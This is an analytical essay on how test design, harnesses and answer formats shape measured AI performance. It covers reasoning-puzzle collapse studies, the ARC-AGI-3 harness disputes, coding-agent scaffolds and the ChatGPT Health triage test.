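River Crossing has a solution if the boat holds at least four people, or if the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the boat's capacity, so a boat that holds three can take up to five pairs across. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues drop the cases with six or more pairs. They explain that the puzzle's structure changes at that size, which understates the problem, since the puzzle then has no solution. They also point out that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable case that takes 11 moves, and that the first mistake could come as early as move four.

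In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a July 2025 replication, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested only solvable cases. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each case, using Apple's prompts with minor changes. The model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few solutions exist.

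The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, for a total of 197 crossings. No actor leaves their agent, so the rule about rival agents never matters. Still, the model produced a correct answer of nearly 200 moves, which shows that length alone does not make it fail.

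The replication attributes Apple's poor River Crossing results to the unsolvable cases, which explains the failures with six or more pairs but cannot explain those with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, the same case that Apple's models failed. Since the prompts were nearly identical, the difference probably lies in the models. The trouble with four and five pairs also looks like a weakness in the model, because the puzzle was solvable and the answer short.

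### Tower of Hanoi in smaller steps

Shojaee and colleagues answered the complaint about output limits by looking at where the mistakes occurred. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the token limit. The first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves with ten disks, and around move 40 of 255 with eight. If the limit had cut an answer short, the moves before the cut should have been correct. They also removed all cases above 12 disks, where the limit could have mattered.

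This reply addresses the actual limit better than it addresses Lawsen's revised argument. A model that predicts its answer will be very long might take shortcuts and make errors, which would fit Apple's finding that models reasoned less on the hardest puzzles.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested that possibility by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. Short requests leave little reason to hurry, so these results count against Lawsen's explanation, though not conclusively. A model that starts in the middle of a solution has to work out which step comes next, which may be harder than continuing its own work. Ten failures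 in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

Another possible excuse is that a model might choose good moves but lose track of the disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (October 2025) removed the need to keep track by connecting models to a simulated puzzle. The model made one move at a time, the software blocked illegal moves, and the model saw the new position after each move along with the full history. Performance collapsed with fewer disks than when the same models wrote out the whole solution at once. The models fell into loops, returning to earlier positions and often repeating what they had done there.

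The study suggests that a model writing a complete solution may partly be reciting one from its training, which is harder to do one move at a time. The study is small, with one run per condition and at most eight disks. Its interactive part also used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 without extended reasoning, so it provides little evidence about the reasoning models in dispute. A harness that handled the model's memory differently might also have broken the loops.

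For puzzles of eight to ten disks, most of the evidence points to a fault in the model, if the question is whether it can execute the procedure alone. But *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that MAKER, a system built around language models, made no mistakes on a task based on the puzzle that took more than a million steps, about as many as a twenty-disk puzzle requires. Under METR's guidelines, the failures in Apple's tests could still count as real if such a system takes a lot of work to build.

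### Checker Jumping and Blocks World

The models' failures on Checker Jumping are harder to blame on the test. Their accuracy collapsed at four checkers of each colour, where the solution takes only 24 moves, so output length does not explain the failure.

Apple also used Checker Jumping to answer critics who suspected that supplying the Tower of Hanoi procedure made no difference because models had already memorised it. Supplying a procedure for Checker Jumping did not help either. But Apple's procedure describes a search, in which the solver tries each possible move and backtracks when stuck. The model still had to find the solution itself, so this was a weaker test of execution than the Tower of Hanoi version. *LEAD* (2026) uses a cleaner design for both puzzles. It supplies the optimal strategy and asks for the position after every move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from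 an error in tracking the position.

In Blocks World, the test deserves more of the blame. Apple asked models for the solution with the fewest moves, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Lawsen points out that finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instructions could have wasted effort on minimizing moves, which earned no extra credit.

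The results also depended heavily on temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. With no randomness, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks. At the normal setting, it solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and did not collapse until 30 blocks. Shojaee and colleagues correctly cite this as evidence that random sampling does not cause the collapse. But if changing the temperature can move the point of collapse that far, that point is a poor measure of what the model can do. Neither the July replication nor the October study included Blocks World.

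### Why accuracy falls so suddenly

One argument against the models is that they fail abruptly as solutions get longer, whereas a constant error rate would make their success rate shrink steadily. In Apple's figures, a first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve only about 46% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Mistakes therefore become more frequent on larger puzzles, which could mean that the model's reasoning breaks down.

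Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a less dramatic explanation. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. They propose that small errors in attention build up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. They derive a formula for accuracy a on a task of length c:

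a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways the answer can plausibly go wrong, Γ is the gamma function, and γ is its incomplete version. When q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this formula with a constant error rate, using two hypothetical models that each succeed half the time at 100 moves.

| Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors (q = 2) |
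|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

With accumulating errors, accuracy stays close to perfect and then drops steeply, even though nothing about the model's method has changed.

Raju and Netrapalli tested this on the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the rightmost 1, whose position from the right identifies the disk. For example, move 4 is 100 in binary, so the model moves the third-smallest disk. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 still collapsed on longer sequences, and the formula fitted their results.

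The formula's fit supports blaming the model for unreliable execution rather than an inability to reason. It does not prove that attention errors are the cause, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and worked only after the researchers made the model follow a particular method.

The prompt also affects the noise, so a better prompt can partly overcome even a weakness in execution. In a multiplication test, Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. Flash, the smaller model, then did better than Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

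### Newer models

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested the models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell quickly as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

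Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden fall in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. Raju and Netrapalli's formula undercuts that inference because it produces a steep fall from noise alone. Utsho and colleagues also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest. Even a gentle decline has such a point, so the size of the drop is better evidence than the existence of a threshold.

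*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports results for two other recent models, Sol and Opus, on a different task that also requires many exact steps. Without tools, each got 3 of 100 problems right at depth 127. At depth 255, Sol got 1 of 100 and Opus none, close to what guessing would achieve. When the researchers let a model write and run code, it solved 44 of 50 deep problems.

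## ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

Critics of Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment blamed the models' failures on the output limit. A similar argument began in 2026 over how much of its own earlier work a model could see in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet, who also created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

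Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. They have to discover by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used by ARC Prize to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition.

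The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring system that rewards efficiency. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished. If a typical successful player needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)², with a cap for beating the human figure. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person therefore scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

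Very different performances on ARC-AGI-3 can get similarly low scores. A model that finishes every level but takes 3.6 times as many actions as a person scores about 8%, while one that plays the first of five levels perfectly and then gets stuck scores about 7%.

### One harness for every model

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it gave every model the same few lines of instructions, with no tools or advice on strategy. It wanted to measure only the model's intelligence, and it reasoned that a harness built for the benchmark's games contains some of its author's. To show this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. With the same instructions and no tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%.

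Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, a team at Duke University built a harness using three of its public games. The harness let the model run Python code to search the record of its past moves. With it, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people take. ARC Prize then tested the harness on the full public set, which the team had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

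The example supports that conclusion less well than it seems. TR87 is not one of the three games the paper names as the harness's targets. If the Duke team had not seen TR87 either, their harness worked almost perfectly on one new game and failed on another, so at least some of its help was general. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls, so something else had kept it at zero.

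In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and blamed the models. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the models noticed what a key did without working out the rule behind it, mistook the games for Tetris or Frogger, and sometimes beat a level without understanding why. Opus tended to stick to a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 often found the right idea but drifted to others without acting on it. One would also expect such drifting from a model that cannot see its earlier reasoning.

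### What the harness discarded

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

Sol writes private reasoning before each action, and the harness deleted this reasoning as soon as Sol had acted. On the next turn, Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest messages whenever the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so Sol could look back on 42 grids at most. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so even a model that needed no more actions than they do would lose access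 to its first moves before finishing the level.

OpenAI ran the games again on a harness that kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn. When the conversation grew too long, the harness replaced the history with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and runs them this way in ChatGPT and Codex. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

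The drop in tokens is good evidence for OpenAI's explanation. Sol would have written more if it had done better by thinking harder, but it wrote less, as one would expect if it no longer had to start from scratch on every turn. OpenAI reports only the combined gain from the two changes, though, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

By METR's criteria, most of this looks like a spurious failure. The fix is easy, and it should help on practically any long task.

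### Why 38.3% does not beat 30.2%

Five days before OpenAI's post, ARC Prize announced a record of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the two companies' results, which came from different tests.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
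| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |

Sol's scores of 13.3% and 38.3% are comparable because the same model played the same games. Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2%, however, come from different models, games and harnesses. OpenAI also ran Sol at maximum reasoning effort, whereas ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at the "high" setting, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains.

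The difference in games is also hard to correct for. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. Sol's two official scores fit the paper's description.

The official test may also not have treated the two companies alike. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's models through an older type of API (the interface through which outside software uses a model) that lacked features Claude's API already had. If so, the test conditions differed more than the common harness suggested.

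Opus 5 may also have benefited from its training. Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. The evidence is only circumstantial, but it points to a gap in ARC Prize's rules, which can keep game-specific strategies out of the harness more easily than out of a model's training.

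According to The Decoder, Chollet responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings that any customer can use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He saw "a potential parity issue" if each company's models ran with different settings, but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

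### Two scores for each model

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra in two ways and decided to report both kinds of result from then on. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

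| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI could not have tuned its settings to the semi-private games, so this result supports its diagnosis much better than its own test on the public games does.

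The low-effort result on the Standard harness is odd, because Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort. A possible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the Standard harness can keep, while a model at low effort does some of that thinking in private reasoning, which the harness deletes. But ARC Prize runs each test only once, so some of the gap may be luck.

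OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure, and many people compared it with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement and cannot be explained by a change of harness.

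The Standard harness had changed since March. The original prompt told the model, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the prompt was reworded around the beginning of June, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, to explicitly invite the model to carry information forward. A model that did not infer from the March wording that its reply also served as its memory would have scored lower than with the new wording. The launch scores are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones, though the new wording probably explains little of the rise from under 1% to over 60%.

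By November, which company was ahead also depended on the harness. On the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). But ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2, presumably with the adapter in both cases. Both models are so close to the maximum that the adapter scores no longer show much about which is better.

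### Custom harnesses on the public games

Other teams built their own harnesses, which Chollet had ruled out for the official leaderboard. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. Part of the gain came because Schema used a higher reasoning effort to replay any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

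NVIDIA reached 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. Its harness, AVO, began as a system for speeding up code that runs on graphics chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory of earlier work, and a supervisor steps in when the main agent is stuck. In its headline summary, NVIDIA compares the 100% with a 30% baseline for the model, but it cautions later in the post that the difference does not measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and test setup also differed. The 30% also came from the semi-private games.

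Anyone can study the public games before building a harness, so near-perfect scores on them are weak evidence about new games. The ARC Prize competition is a better test because it uses the fully private set. Tufa Labs won it in December with a score of 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). So a system built for ARC-AGI-3 can cope with games its makers have never seen, which the Duke example had seemed to cast doubt on. The result doesn't show whether such a system would be good at anything else, which is what ARC Prize cared about when it banned custom harnesses.

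### Coding, where the harness matters less

The harness makes much less difference on most coding tests. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, July 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on three open-source harnesses. Each combination attempted the same 50 command-line tasks, with a 15-minute limit per task.

| Harness | Qwen: tasks passed | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tasks passed | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
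|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

For a given model, changing the harness moved the pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points but changed the tokens per solved task by a factor of about 40. With 50 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points, so most of the differences in pass rate could easily be due to chance.

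The harnesses also failed in different ways, whichever model they ran. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution, and OpenCode never submitted a wrong solution but more often ran out of time. A user would notice these differences even where the pass rates are equal.

The factor of 40 may partly reflect differences in how the harnesses count tokens. With Qwen, Goose's total is roughly 750 tokens per turn, including everything the model read. That is very little for a harness that sends instructions, a list of files and the conversation so far. Goose may leave out text that it sends repeatedly, and Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. The totals for OpenHands and OpenCode differ by less than a factor of two.

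Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same model on the same harness, a control that the July study lacked. They tested seven models on three harnesses. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. They note that repeated runs alone could produce a gap almost as large as the July study's 8 points.

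Some real effects remained, but they depended on which harness was paired with which model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not let the model continue a reply that had hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points higher than one of them. An evaluator who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

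The most likely reason coding differs from ARC-AGI-3 is that a coding agent's work is stored in files. If the harness drops part of the conversation, the agent can open the files and see what it has done. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 has only the current grid and whatever the harness passes on. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) offers some support for this. With a context window of only 20,480 tokens, a harness that managed the context better raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger window, the two harnesses performed similarly on the same benchmark.

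Limited memory cannot be the only cause, though. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work such as looking things up and preparing documents, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 of 77 tasks on Codex but only 10 on Qwen Code, a rival developer's harness. The study attributes such gaps partly to how well a harness helps the model reconcile conflicting evidence and turn it into a usable document.

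### The same test for all, or each model's own

A common harness is the natural choice for ranking models because it stops a company from raising its score through clever engineering around the model. But the harness has to be neutral in its effects as well as its wording. The official harness of July discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, which hurt a model that reasons privately more than it would hurt one that reasons in its visible reply. This also departed from ARC Prize's aim of giving people and AI systems the same testing procedure, because the people in its testing centre could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

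ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That ability is reasonable to test, but including it makes the Standard score partly a measure of note-taking. Anyone who reads 62.7% as a measure of Astra's puzzle-solving ability will greatly underestimate that ability.

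Testing each model with its own company's settings comes closer to measuring its capability and to matching what most users will experience. Someone who plays these games through ChatGPT or Codex uses a model that retains its reasoning. A developer who connects through OpenAI's older API may not, so the Standard score could be a better guide to reliability for that developer.

The main objection is that outsiders can't see everything a company does behind its API. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that the best ideas from custom harnesses would end up behind the API. This had already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside harness and became part of OpenAI's o1. Customers can check whether a setting is open to everyone, as Chollet requires, but they have to trust the company when it says nobody designed the setting for the benchmark. Hidden games reduce the need for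 trust, since a setting tuned to the public games should help less on new ones.

For coding, the choice of harness seems to matter mainly for cost. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 private tasks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses and on a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower on Anthropic's harness than on the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher on OpenAI's. Both differences were well within the margin of error. The neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5.

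ARC Prize has not held the budget constant, even with a common harness. Its testing policy caps a run at $10,000. Opus 4.8 exceeded that limit in June, and ARC Prize then planned to cap spending on each game. Astra's runs in September cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, and the most expensive used the Standard harness.

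## ChatGPT Health and the multiple-choice triage test

A 2026 dispute over medical advice was about how a model had to give its answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it on triage, or judging how urgently a patient needs care. In February they reported in *Nature Medicine* that it had underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

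For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. The team made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. They entered each of the resulting 960 prompts in a new conversation.

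The prompt used a forced-choice format, in which the model must answer with one of a few fixed options. After an explanation of up to 150 words, ChatGPT Health had to choose one letter:

- A: monitor at home.
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks.
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- D: go to the emergency room now.

The prompt also told it to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

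### Thirty-three responses

Half of the 60 cases had a single correct answer, and that answer was D in only four of them. Two of the four described the same asthma attack, one with measurements and one without. The other two described diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The four cases had 16 variants each, which produced 64 responses, and 33 of those were too low.

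| Emergency case | Rated too low by ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

The headline figure is therefore an average of 87.5% for asthma and 15.6% for ketoacidosis, and doesn't accurately describe either condition. The 16 variants also add little independent evidence, because they share almost all of their text. In the journal's published peer-review file, a reviewer made this point about all 960 responses, and the researchers agreed.

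The same reviewer had earlier worried about the small number of emergencies, so the team tested stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a torn aorta on 27 January. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency room in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the share of emergencies rated too low from 51.6% to 17%. The new figure is no more trustworthy, since the mix of emergencies is just as arbitrary and OpenAI may have updated the model in between. But the drop shows how much the result depends on which emergencies are in the test. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, described the pattern more usefully when he told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that the chatbot got textbook emergencies right but had trouble judging how long a patient could wait.

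The answer key also affected the figure. For another 12 scenarios, including appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, the key accepted either C or D, and 99.5% of ChatGPT Health's answers were acceptable. Advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was therefore marked correct for suspected appendicitis but wrong for the asthma attack.

### Objections to the prompt

The reviewer also thought the prompts were unlike anything a real patient would write, and suggested letting the model answer freely. In their reply, the researchers acknowledged that they had tried only one template. They had chosen fixed options to make the answers easy to compare and leave little room for interpretation, and they added the format to the paper's limitations. They also dropped "Under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence" from the title after another reviewer pointed out that they had tested only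 one product.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower made a similar complaint, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while the company worked on its safety.

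Ramaswamy and colleagues expected the model to do no better in real use than in their test, because real patients give incomplete information. That is plausible, but their data can't show it. In a conversation, the model can also ask for the missing information.

But the lack of follow-up questions doesn't explain some of the misses well. In the asthma case with measurements, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of an inhaler had brought only partial relief. The prompt also included an oxygen level of 93–94%, a raised carbon dioxide level, and a peak flow (a measure of how fast someone can breathe out) well below the patient's best. ChatGPT Health had much of what a doctor would ask for, but it chose too low a level of urgency in 13 of 16 variants.

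ChatGPT Health's written explanations matched the letters it chose. The study's supplement quotes several explanations for the asthma case, in which the model noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised prompt medical attention. For ketoacidosis, the model sometimes named the condition correctly but treated the patient's stable vital signs as reassuring. The letters do not seem to have misrepresented the model's advice, at least in these examples, though it wrote the explanations under a prompt that required it to choose one of the four options.

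### The first reply blamed the format

In March, three researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney argued that the test had produced the failures (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*). ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested GPT-5.2, two Claude models and two Gemini models instead. They used 17 cases they had written themselves, including an asthma attack and ketoacidosis.

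They put each case in a patient's words and gave it to the models both with the Mount Sinai restrictions and with no instructions about how to answer. Two language models then read the free-text replies and assigned each to one of the four levels. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the restrictions and 70.1% without them.

The most striking result came from the asthma case, in which the researchers changed only the answer format and ran each model 25 times.

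| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

For this description of this case, the format clearly changed the results for three of the models. But the reply's title claimed much more, and some of the reply's other results suggested the opposite.

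When the researchers shortened the asthma case to a message in a patient's words, but kept the requirement to answer with a letter and the other restrictions, all five models chose emergency care every time. So the letter requirement caused failures only in combination with certain wording. The wording of the Mount Sinai cases did not have this effect on GPT-5.2, which chose emergency care in all 16 variants of both the asthma and ketoacidosis cases when given the original prompts without measurements. On the Macquarie team's own asthma case, with the full set of Mount Sinai instructions, it chose emergency care in only 1 of 25 runs.

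Removing the restrictions from the original prompts also tended to make the models' advice less urgent. The researchers gave all five models one variant of each of those two cases. With the exact prompt, 6 of 10 answers recommended emergency care. When the researchers removed the instructions but kept the patient's question, the two judges agreed that 4 of 20 answers recommended emergency care. Removing the question's framing as well reduced this to 1 of 20. Most of the changes were for the worse, although the reply describes them as mixed.

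One result looks like a weakness in a model. On the original ketoacidosis prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 chose emergency care in all eight variants that had no reassuring remark from friends or family, but in only one of the eight that had such a remark. The answer format was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference. A real patient might well mention such a remark.

### The original cases reversed the result

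In a later version of the reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues went back to the 60 original cases and tested six models. They rewrote every case as a patient might tell it, keeping the clinical facts. A clinician reviewed the rewrites and judged that eight conveyed a different level of urgency from the original. The team replaced eight rewrites before the final test, including the one for the ketoacidosis case that included measurements.

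| Wording | Answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Rated too low, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Mount Sinai prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The free-text format, which had done better in the first version, now did worst. The difference was largest on the four emergency cases, the same two asthma and two ketoacidosis cases that the 51.6% figure came from. With six models and four cases, the percentages in the last column represent 4, 12 and 5 misses out of 24.

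The 17% can't be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's 51.6% to show that the six models were three times as safe, because the 51.6% covers all 16 variants of each case and the replication used only one. On the matching variants, ChatGPT Health had rated one of the four cases too low, and four cases are too few to distinguish it from the other models.

Some of the free-text answers that were counted as misses included advice to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a particular symptom appeared. This advice doesn't fit any of the scale's four levels, because same-day care is sooner than C but less urgent than D, and the emergency advice applies only if the symptom appears. A scorer who has to pick one letter will pick C, so the answer counts as a miss, just as it would if the model had told the patient to see someone within two days. When the models had to pick the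 letter themselves, they chose D more often.

Whether "be seen today" is a dangerous answer depends on the patient. Someone whose asthma attack is getting worse could lose hours waiting for a clinic appointment. But if the answer also says clearly when to go to the emergency department, the patient is safer than with the letter C alone, and the score doesn't reflect that.

### Separating wording from answer format

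The exact Mount Sinai prompt differs from patient-style messages answered in free text in both wording and type of answer. A two-by-two comparison separates the effects of these differences by testing each wording with each type of answer. The later version completes the comparison by adding a fourth format, which keeps the Mount Sinai text but removes the instructions about answering.

With patient-style wording, requiring a letter answer raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points and cut the share of emergencies rated too low from 50% to 21%. When a letter was required, switching from the Mount Sinai prompt to patient-style wording raised accuracy by only 2.6 points and left the emergency results about the same. So the extra emergency misses came with the free-text answers, not the patients' language. The comparison between wordings isolates its variable less well, because the Mount Sinai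 prompt also asks for an explanation and a confidence level, and forbids questions.

These results no longer supported the claim that forced choice had made capable models look unsafe. The researchers changed "not model capability" in their title to "not only model capability", which fits the evidence much better. A further experiment in the same paper shows that the choice of model matters as well as the format. The researchers gave nine model configurations the patient-style messages with a longer prompt that asked the model to act as an experienced clinician and to distinguish how serious a problem is from how urgent it is. Accuracy ranged from 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant. Each configuration ran only once per case, but a gap of 14 cases out of 60 is unlikely to be due to chance.

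That experiment also had a scoring bug. At first, the program that extracted the answers could not handle formatting marks, and it wrongly recorded some models as rating cases too high. The researchers fixed the bug before reporting these figures.

### Disputed answer keys

All of these percentages depend on the answer key being right, and a clinician working with the Macquarie team disagreed with it on some cases. The clinician also found some of the original presentations medically atypical. The team did not change those features because it wanted to test the same cases.

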